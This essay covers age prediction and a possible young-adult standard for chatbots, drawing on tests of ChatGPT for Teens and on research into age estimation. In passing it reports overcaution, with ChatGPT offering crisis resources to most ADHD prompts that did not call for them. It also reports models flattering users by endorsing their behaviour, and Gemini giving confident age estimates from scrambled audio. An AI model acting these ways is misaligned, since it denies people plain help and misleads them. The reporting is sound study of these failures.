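Half the speakers in that test were minors, which makes the second figure better than it would be in practice. If only 100 of a service's 1,000 users were minors, a system with the same error rates would flag about 90 of them, but also about 56 of the 900 adults. Nearly four in ten of the people it flagged would be adults.

Human readers also struggled. Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 read 40 of the conversations, chosen to include many hard ones, and judged 73 per cent correctly. On the five borderline conversations they were right 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Text is even less likely to show whether someone is 25 or 26, because people don't leave school or their parents' control at 26. Zhang and colleagues advise companies not to use such a system alone for automatic decisions with serious consequences.

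A voice gives more clues to a speaker's age than a transcript does. For *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Stewart, Kraus and colleagues played recordings of American children under 13 to three AI models. For one set of recordings, Gemini wrongly judged the speaker to be over 13 in 12 per cent of its answers, compared with more than half when it had only the transcripts. Across all the models and recordings, the error rate ranged from 2.5 to 42.5 per cent.

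Repeated attempts make it more likely that a child will be mistaken for someone older. When the researchers added background noise, only 6 per cent of Gemini's answers were wrong, but after 27 attempts per child it had judged 68 per cent of the children to be over 13 at least once. Faulty software can also go unnoticed. In an early round of the experiment, a bug scrambled the recordings, and Gemini still gave confident estimates, averaging 37 years, for children aged 5 to 10.

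A company must also decide how to treat a user when an age check gives no answer. One OpenAI model often refused to judge short recordings, and 42.5 per cent of the answers it did give were wrong. If a service treated every child the model refused to judge as a child, the overall error rate would fall to 15 per cent, but if it treated them all as adults, the rate would rise to 80 per cent.

### How OpenAI predicts age

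According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT defaults to teen protections when the company isn't confident about a user's age or has too little information. OpenAI predicts age from the age the user stated, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about. The company can repeat the prediction, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be switched to the teen one.

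Suppose OpenAI wrongly predicts that a 20-year-old who does her coursework late at night is under 18. She gets an email and a prompt to verify her age, and can keep using the teen version in the meantime. If she chooses to verify, an outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both, depending on her country. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI doesn't receive either, but it receives and stores her date of birth or estimated age.

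The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If ChatGPT treats a 17-year-old as an adult, she must verify her age to get the protections back. OpenAI doesn't let her parents do it for her, and she may not want to do it herself.

OpenAI uses age prediction only to separate minors from adults. The same signals would probably be less useful for separating younger adults from older ones, since a 28-year-old doctoral student may also write about coursework at midnight.

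### How often the prediction is wrong

There is little independent research on how accurately any company predicts age from behaviour, according to Rescorla and colleagues. The best-known figure for ChatGPT is that its system classified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan attributes this figure to a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder puts the number of ChatGPT users under 18 at about 100 million a week, so at that rate about 12 million minors would get adult settings.

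A company can lower this error rate by treating more adults as minors, so the rate is hard to judge without knowing the share of adults mistaken for minors. Some adults have ended up in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from paying subscribers, one of whom threatened to delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The system probably makes this mistake most often with 18- and 19-year-olds, whose habits are closest to those of 17-year-olds, so some young adults probably already have teen protections by accident.

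A test by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, had a worse result than the 12 per cent figure suggests. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how testers sent about 1,000 messages from adult accounts over a week, mentioning puberty, school lockers and homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, the group's Youth AI Safety Institute reports the same failure. A week may be too short for a system that relies on long-term patterns, but a child could have many conversations in that time.

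Other developers also concentrate on finding minors. Google uses signals such as search history and YouTube viewing, while Character.ai uses activity on its service and some data from other companies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users to have an account and disables accounts that seem to belong to minors, according to Koh. If Anthropic mistakes an adult for a minor, that person could therefore lose the whole service, whereas the same mistake by OpenAI removes only some features.

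Anthropic has also begun asking a small number of users for an ID and a selfie, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports. Under a policy that took effect in July 2026, it may collect measurements of a user's face, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

### Why a band is harder than a cut-off

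An invented example shows how errors of a few years would affect different rules. Suppose a service's age estimates follow a bell curve centred on each user's true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average error would be about 2.4 years, slightly less than that of the best system in NIST's test on visa photographs.

With a cut-off at 18, the share of users of a given true age who are treated as minors is Φ((18 − true age) / 3), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For people who have just turned 19, this is Φ(−1/3), or about 37 per cent. About 37 per cent of those who have just turned 17 are treated as adults.

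The service can let fewer minors through by raising the cut-off to 25. Only about 0.4 per cent of the 17-year-olds would then pass, but the service would treat about 98 per cent of the 19-year-olds as minors. Real systems may let more minors through. In one round of NIST's test with a threshold of 25, the lowest false positive rate was 1.7 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. NIST counts a false positive when software judges someone below an age limit to be at or above the threshold.

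Now suppose the service had separate settings for young adults aged 18 through 25. The table shows how the same estimates would classify people of different ages.

| Exact age | Estimated under 18 (%) | Estimated 18 to 25 (%) | Estimated 26 or over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 63.1 | 36.8 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 36.9 | 62.1 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 9.1 | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| 26 | 0.4 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 90.9 |

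About 18 per cent of people aged exactly 22 are placed outside the band, half below it and half above, even though 22 is its midpoint. About 9 per cent of 30-year-olds are placed inside it. A single cut-off at 18 would hardly ever misclassify a 30-year-old, who is 12 years past it, but the band adds a second edge at 26, only four years away.

If the service had equal numbers of users at every age from 10 to 34, it would place about 30 per cent of young adults outside the young-adult band. About 15 per cent of the people it placed in it would be minors, who would get weaker protection than the service intends.

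A buffer can't easily solve this. If people had to look 25 before the service stopped treating them as minors, the buffer would cover almost the whole young-adult age band, and about 84 per cent of 22-year-olds would get the teen version or have to show an ID.

More accurate estimates would help, especially in the middle of the 18-to-25 band. If the average error fell to 1.1 years, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, and only about 0.4 per cent of 22-year-olds would be estimated to be outside the band. But about 24 per cent of people who had just turned 19 would still appear to be under 18. About half of people on their 18th or 26th birthday would be placed on the wrong side of the boundary, however small the errors were.

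### What it costs to check every adult

Checking documents would avoid most of these errors, but the company would have to check older adults too, because otherwise a 20-year-old could claim to be 40. In Britain, where young adults make up an eighth of all adults, that would mean checking seven older adults for every young adult.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls ID checks a privacy compromise for adults but thinks that protecting teenagers justifies it (*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, 2025). He also observes that people tell AI increasingly personal things, which makes linking an account to a verified identity more serious. His argument is weaker for a young-adult standard, because the people it would protect are adults with the same claim to privacy as other adults.

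In most current systems, the company that checks a user's age learns the user's name or sees their face, and learns which service they want to use. Rescorla and colleagues point out that users cannot confirm that the company handles this information properly. One such company, Persona, serves ChatGPT, Claude and Roblox, so a leak from it could affect users of all three, although quick deletion of documents limits the damage.

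An age band also requires the service to keep more information than a minimum age does. To enforce a minimum age of 18, the service only needs to record that a user has passed the check, because she will always be old enough after that. For a band that ends at 26, it must keep her age or date of birth so it can change her settings when she leaves the band.

Age checks can also drive adults away. In a British poll that Rescorla and colleagues cite, fewer than 15 per cent of adults said they would be likely to prove their age to visit a pornography site. People may be more willing to prove it for a chatbot, since many already have accounts. But someone who wants to ask about debt or depression may also prefer to stay anonymous.

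Predicting age from behaviour means most users don't have to show a document, but the company needs a record of what they do and has a reason to keep it longer. A more private option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a phone prove its owner is in a certain age range without revealing her name or date of birth. Google has introduced a limited version. It could in principle prove that someone is 26 or over, but it depends on digital IDs that many people don't have.

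### Using the product's audience instead

A university that buys a chatbot for its first-year students can tell the supplier that first-year students will use it. A standard for young adults could then apply to that product without the supplier learning any student's age. A 45-year-old first-year student would get the same version as her classmates, but this would do her little harm if, for example, the standard only required the chatbot to disclose paid recommendations.

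Developers already rely on other organisations to know their audiences. Anthropic asks organisations that offer its models to minors to add safeguards such as age verification, because those organisations best understand how people will use their products. OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for teachers that schools and districts manage. A standard for products aimed at young adults could divide responsibility the same way, without the age checks.

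This approach would miss most of the conversations young adults have with AI, because they mainly use general assistants. Companies might also avoid the standard by saying a companion app is for all adults while advertising it only on university campuses. A regulator could check for this without asking users for identification, by looking at where the company advertises and whom the app's characters resemble, much as European courts consider which group a seller is targeting.

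## What a standard for young adults could require, and the objections

A company that knows or can assume that many of its users are young adults still has to decide what its chatbot should do differently for them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't seem to have published rules for ages 18 to 25. The closest precedent is OpenAI's standard for teenagers, and outside testers have checked how well ChatGPT follows it.

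### What teenagers get and what adults get

OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec is the company's written rules for its models. Under the October 2025 edition, ChatGPT should follow an adult's instructions unless a request calls for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the harmful part. That December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals. Under these principles, the model also should not talk down to teenagers or treat them as adults.

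Altman gives two examples of how he thinks ChatGPT should treat adults and under-18s differently. It shouldn't flirt much by default, and should do so on request only for adults. It should also help an adult, including a 19-year-old on a creative writing course, with a short story in which a character commits suicide, but it shouldn't give a 17-year-old that help.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, also reminds teenagers about Study mode when they seem to be looking for a homework shortcut. Study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. Other reminders encourage breaks and warn against uploading private photographs. The updated rules for teenagers ban violent role-play in the first person, even when it is mild.

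### How well the teenage rules worked

In October 2026, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Testers at the group's Youth AI Safety Institute had sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 different prompts about mental health called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to a 13-year-old.

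| What the reply did | Before launch (%) | After launch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| Referred the user to a specific health professional | 68 | 58 |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46 | 37 |
| Did at least one of these | 77 | 74 |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |

If the two rounds count as independent samples, the margin of error around each change is about 6 to 10 points. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent could easily be chance, while the 10-point falls are just large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. The changes also differed widely by topic, which the averages don't show. After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for drugs and alcohol.

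These results don't show that the teenage settings caused the changes. OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds, and the testers did not measure how often scorers agreed on the same reply. The testers judged much of the advice itself to be sound. In replies about eating disorders, for example, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories and recognised fainting as a sign of physical danger.

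The new rules seem to have done little to make ChatGPT less like a friend. The testers ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, and most replies after the launch were similar to those before it. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both before and after the launch that she didn't have to stop. The homework reminders had little effect either. With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments after the launch, compared with about 80 per cent before it.

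OpenAI disputes the tests of parental alerts, in which more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts during conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The company told NPR that the testers hadn't waited long enough for the links between accounts to become active (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The Institute replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours this takes. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), though this funding hardly explains such a harsh rating.

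The most relevant result for a young-adult standard may be that the testers found no meaningful difference between ChatGPT's replies to a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's. A standard for ages 18 to 25 would depend on a finer distinction than ChatGPT appears to make now.

### Two other companies' age rules

Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18 or over, so Claude has no version for teenagers. Google lets teenagers use Gemini with extra protections and offers a version to children under 13 through accounts their parents supervise.

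A separate teenage version doesn't guarantee a better result. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Claude as a moderate risk, while Common Sense Media rates both Gemini's teenage protections and its version for younger children as high risk. The comparison is rough because such ratings combine many judgments and may date from different months. Still, it is a reason to examine how a chatbot treats all users before adding a mode for one age group.

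### What the chatbot would do differently

A standard could begin with political and moral questions. If a user asked which party to vote for, the chatbot would by default set out the main arguments on each side. It would not argue for one side unless the user asked it to. In trials, conversations of a few minutes have shifted both political opinions and moral ratings, though the effect was not clearly larger among young adults. The drawback is that someone who wants a straight answer gets a summary of different views. A careless version of the rule would also produce false balance on factual matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Otherwise, the rule would be as useful to a 60-year-old voter as to a first-time voter.

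Claims about other people's behavior need a different rule. If a chatbot states that most students drink heavily or have credit card debt, it should name the survey, the group and the year, or say that it has no source. The main benefit would be accuracy, since correcting students' beliefs about how much their peers drink has had small effects at best on their own drinking. The rule would sometimes leave users without an answer, and an accurate figure might show them that a risky habit is more common than they had thought. The rule would help anyone entering an unfamiliar group, including a 40-year-old in a new profession.

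Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse users' behaviour more often than people do, which is a reason to make chatbots less agreeable. If a user describes a quarrel with a flatmate, the chatbot might ask how the flatmate would describe it. That would help at any age, but it could be cruel to ask a woman who describes being hit by her boyfriend for his side, so the standard would have to exempt accounts of abuse.

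Limits on romantic role-play would take the most away from users. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health. That is weak evidence for denying a 22-year-old role-play that a 26-year-old may have. A milder rule would allow the role-play but bar the character from starting a romance unprompted or pleading with users when they log off. This rule would benefit older adults too. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who studies adolescents, told NPR that a human-like style isn't acceptable for children and probably isn't for adults either.

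The case is stronger for commercial recommendations, because hidden promotion nearly tripled the share of people choosing sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. A standard could require a chatbot to keep paid promotion out of all its advice, or at least out of advice on loans, betting and other products that can do lasting damage. Most of the cost would fall on the company, although users might end up with a worse free service. The rule would also have to cover more than advertisements. The Institute's testers saw no advertisements on a 13-year-old's free accounts, but ChatGPT often recommended products there with photographs, prices and links to buy them. OpenAI may not have been paid for these recommendations, but a user can't easily tell whether it was.

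The last candidate is a requirement that chatbots refer users to other people more often. For lonely first-year students, a chatbot was a poor substitute for texting another student. But unnecessary referrals irritate users, who may eventually overlook one they need. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of its replies to 30 prompts about attention disorder (ADHD), though none of the prompts called for one. People of all ages need good referrals, but these should fit the person. A new student, for example, may not know that her university has a counselling service.

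### Four ways to apply the rules

| Who gets the new behaviour | Does the company need to know ages? | Young adults it misses | Older adults it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No | None | All |
| Users aged 18 to 25 | Yes | Those whose age it gets wrong | Those it mistakes for young adults |
| Users of products aimed at young adults | No | Those who use general assistants | Those who use the same product |
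| Users who show signs of vulnerability | No | Those who show no signs | Those who show signs, or seem to |

Applying a rule to everyone is the simplest choice when it barely inconveniences users, as with requiring the AI to name the source of a statistic. But limiting romantic role-play for everyone would restrict millions of people whom nobody thinks are at special risk. Applying that limit only to young adults would exempt most of them, but it would require age checks that put many users in the wrong age group.

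The rules for products aimed at young adults could be more detailed than those for general assistants, because a university already has its own exam dates, student surveys and information about its counselling service. A general assistant would have to work out where each user studies and find the same information for thousands of universities.

Responding to signs of vulnerability seems to fit best, since it would help a frightened 45-year-old as readily as a frightened 20-year-old, but people disagree about what counts as a sign. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, interviewed 26 parents and experts in developmental psychology about real conversations that users aged 13 to 21 had had with companion characters. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated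 references to self-harm or growing dependence. The experts wanted to alert other people only in a crisis. Both groups preferred ending a risky conversation gradually to refusing suddenly.

These are opinions, and the study did not test whether either approach protects anyone. The experts' approach also reduces users' privacy, because a chatbot can detect a pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier conversations.

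Errors in detecting distress also matter. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations involve a user in serious distress, and software detects 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. That would be acceptable if the chatbot asked whether the user was safe, but a serious problem if the company locked the account or rang the user's mother.

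### A question about study drugs

Suppose a student asks his university's assistant whether "everyone" takes study drugs, meaning prescription stimulants used without a prescription, and that 8 per cent of students in the university's latest survey said they had done so in the past year. An assistant with no standard might reassure him that lots of students do and that he shouldn't feel bad. The table shows what it might reply under three possible standards. All the replies are invented.

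| Standard | Reply |
|---|---|
| Adult | No. In last year's survey here, about 8 in 100 students said they had taken them in the past year. They can keep you awake, but there's little good evidence that they improve grades for people without ADHD. They raise your heart rate and blood pressure, and pills from an unknown source may be fake. |
| Teenage | No, most students don't. I can't help you get or use them, because they can be dangerous unless a doctor has checked you. I can help you plan your revision. Please also talk to a parent or another adult you trust, especially if you've already taken something. |
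| Young adult | No. In last year's survey here, about 8 in 100 students said they had taken them in the past year, though it may be more among your friends. They can keep you awake, but there's little good evidence that they improve grades for people without ADHD. They raise your heart rate and blood pressure, and pills from an unknown source may be fake. If you're behind with work, I can help you plan the week, and your tutor can tell you about extensions. |

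The young-adult reply contains everything in the adult one, so a 45-year-old student would lose nothing by getting it instead. It adds a warning about the limits of the figure and an offer of help with the pressure that may have prompted the question.

The standards differ more if the student then writes that he has a pill and asks whether he can take it with coffee. Under the teenage standard, the assistant would discourage him and urge him to talk to someone. Under the other two, it should explain that caffeine adds to the strain on the heart, ask about heart problems and other medicines, and describe the symptoms that need urgent care. He may take the pill whatever the assistant says, so withholding the information would make him less safe.

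Even the standard for teenagers doesn't reliably produce the intended reply. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager get pills for finals week, but it didn't suggest talking to an adult, a helpline or a doctor. A refusal alone doesn't help the teenager cope with exams.

Some first-year university students are 17. ChatGPT for Teens covers free and paid personal plans, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), so an account that a university manages may have no teenage mode. The university would have to choose between giving everyone the young-adult version and giving its youngest students a separate one. It has students' dates of birth, so it could offer the separate version without estimating their ages.

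The student also needs to know who can read his question. Many universities treat misusing prescription drugs as a disciplinary offence. If he suspects that the assistant reports to the dean, he will ask his friends instead, and they may be why he believes everyone does it. A standard for university assistants should therefore require that students be told plainly, before their first message, what staff can see.

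### Defaults that users can change

A company could apply the more restrictive rules as defaults. Altman's rule on flirtation already works this way, since adults get flirtation only if they ask for it. If the defaults apply to all adults and any adult can change them, nobody has to prove that they are 26 or older.

The weakness is that the people most at risk may be the first to change the setting. Someone who depends on a companion character will probably want it warmer. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that even teenagers can turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI does instruct the model not to encourage emotional dependence.

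A company could also make a change take effect the next day. A student who wants an openly romantic companion at two in the morning after a break-up could still have one, but she would decide when she was calmer. Cohen and colleagues' experiment on self-control under negative emotion gives this idea a little support. Older adults would have to wait only a few hours, so the delay too could apply to everyone.

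### Autonomy and discrimination law

OpenAI's internal phrase, according to Altman, is "Treat our adult users like adults". A 19-year-old can vote, marry and sign a lease, so it seems odd that she should need protection from a flattering chatbot. This objection is strong against rules that take something away from her. It is weaker against rules that restrain the company, because she is no less free to ask for advice if the adviser can't be secretly paid. A rule requiring less flattery falls between the two, since some people know they are being flattered and like it. Letting users choose how flattering the chatbot is would deal with most such cases.

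A standard for young adults could also conflict with age discrimination law. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination in services, but only against people aged 18 and over. A company can therefore give a 17-year-old a different chatbot without justifying it under that ban. If it gives a 20-year-old a worse service than a 30-year-old, it may have to show that the difference is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. With the present evidence, it would struggle to justify blocking romantic role-play for young adults. Adding the source of a statistic would hardly count as worse treatment.

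American law varies more. In 2018, a California appeals court let a lawsuit go ahead against the dating app Tinder, which had charged users aged 30 and over more for its premium service. Tinder argued that younger people had less money, but the court said this generalisation did not justify treating every older user differently. A court might likewise reject a company's assumption that all young adults are gullible. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 also covers universities that receive federal money, but it allows some age distinctions, for instance where a programme needs them to operate normally.

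A law requiring the separate standard would remove much of this risk, as Britain's lower stake limit for young gamblers does for betting companies. In the United States, such a law would still have to survive a free-speech challenge.

### Age as a weak proxy, and help withheld

Age is a poor guide to any one person's maturity, but defenders of an age band can reply that the law often uses crude age limits. No country lets a mature 12-year-old drive, because testing everyone's maturity would be slow, intrusive and open to bias. But a chatbot has information that a licensing office lacks. If a user mentions that she is taking out her first loan or hasn't slept for three days, it can respond to that directly. An age band still has some value for users who reveal nothing like this.

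Doctors probably worry most that a cautious chatbot will withhold help. The antidepressant warnings are one precedent, and the Institute's tests suggest how it might happen by accident. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, nearly all replies to the 201 serious prompts contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. Replies to the mental-health prompts also became about half as long, which is easier on someone in distress, but their reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth grade. Nobody seems to have intended the replies to contain fewer questions or be harder to read.

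One remedy is to write the standard mainly as a list of things a good reply contains. A company worried about lawsuits would probably comply with a rule against "encouraging drug use" by having its AI refuse to discuss drugs. Refusing wouldn't satisfy a rule that a reply about stimulants must mention heart risks and a source of confidential help.

### When a model knows the reader's age

Telling a model that a user is 20 may change more than the standard intends. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had three models write short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy, and told them the reader's age group and sex. The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1, all older than the ones most people use now. Messages for younger people and for men tended to be more assertive, while those for older people and women tended to be warmer and more tentative.

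Islam scored each message by its wording:

index = (H − L) / (H + L) + (C − U) / (C + U) + 0.1 × K

H is the number of verbs that suggest high control over events, and L is the number that suggest low control. C is the number of words that express certainty, such as "must", U is the number of hedges, such as "might", and K is the number of commands. A message with three high-control verbs, one low-control verb, two words of certainty, one hedge and two commands scores 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.2, or about 1.03.

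Differences between the age groups on this index varied by model. The index also measures forceful language, not persuasion, so a high-scoring message may convince nobody. In one part of the audit, the odds of words such as "kind" and "caring" were three to six times as high in messages for people over 65 as in those for everyone else. But each model had written only four messages for that age group, so the result is less dramatic than it looks.

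The audit's messages were all about energy, and its models had instructions to target a particular reader, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have. Still, the audit gives a reason to withhold the user's age from the model where possible. A company could put the required behaviour in the instructions (for example, "name the source of any claim about what students do") without mentioning that the user is 20.

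### Testing before and after release

The Institute's tests are a good pattern for a young-adult standard. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how testers play a range of young people, from curious to vulnerable, and often send the same prompt several times because a chatbot's answers vary. For the most serious harms, the group currently expects a chatbot to recognise at least 95 per cent of clear crisis messages.

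A company could improve on this design by running the old and new versions on the same days, so that any difference between them would come from the new rules and not from a change in the model. It should also send identical prompts from accounts registered to people aged 17, 19, 24 and 40, and use scorers who don't know which account received each reply. That would show whether the standard takes effect at the right ages and whether the replies have become condescending to 19-year-olds.

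A company would need about 310 prompts for each version, compared with the Institute's 201, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in hotline referrals from 33 to 23 per cent. It would need at least 59 prompts without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot meets the 95 per cent threshold, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Both figures assume that the prompts are independent, so near-copies of the same message would not count separately.

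The scorers should check for unnecessary caution as carefully as for danger. Half the prompts might be ordinary questions about contraception, alcohol or debt that call for a full answer. A version that sends everyone to a helpline would catch every crisis but fail on these prompts.

Tests with invented users can't show whether the standard helps anyone. After release, a company could give the new behaviour to a random half of its adult users for a few months, keeping every crisis protection for both halves. It could then ask volunteers from each half how lonely they were, what they thought other people their age did, and whether the chatbot had refused them something they needed. If it included older adults, it could also see whether young adults gained more, which is the assumption behind a separate standard. The comparison needs a large sample, but ChatGPT is big enough to provide one,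 with more than a billion users.

OpenAI has started publishing teenage safety results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. OpenAI could add results for users aged 18 to 25 without changing the product. The Institute also asks companies to give outside researchers access before and after release. Without that access, testers have to set up accounts with invented ages and, as in the dispute over parental alerts, may find out only afterwards how a feature was supposed to work.
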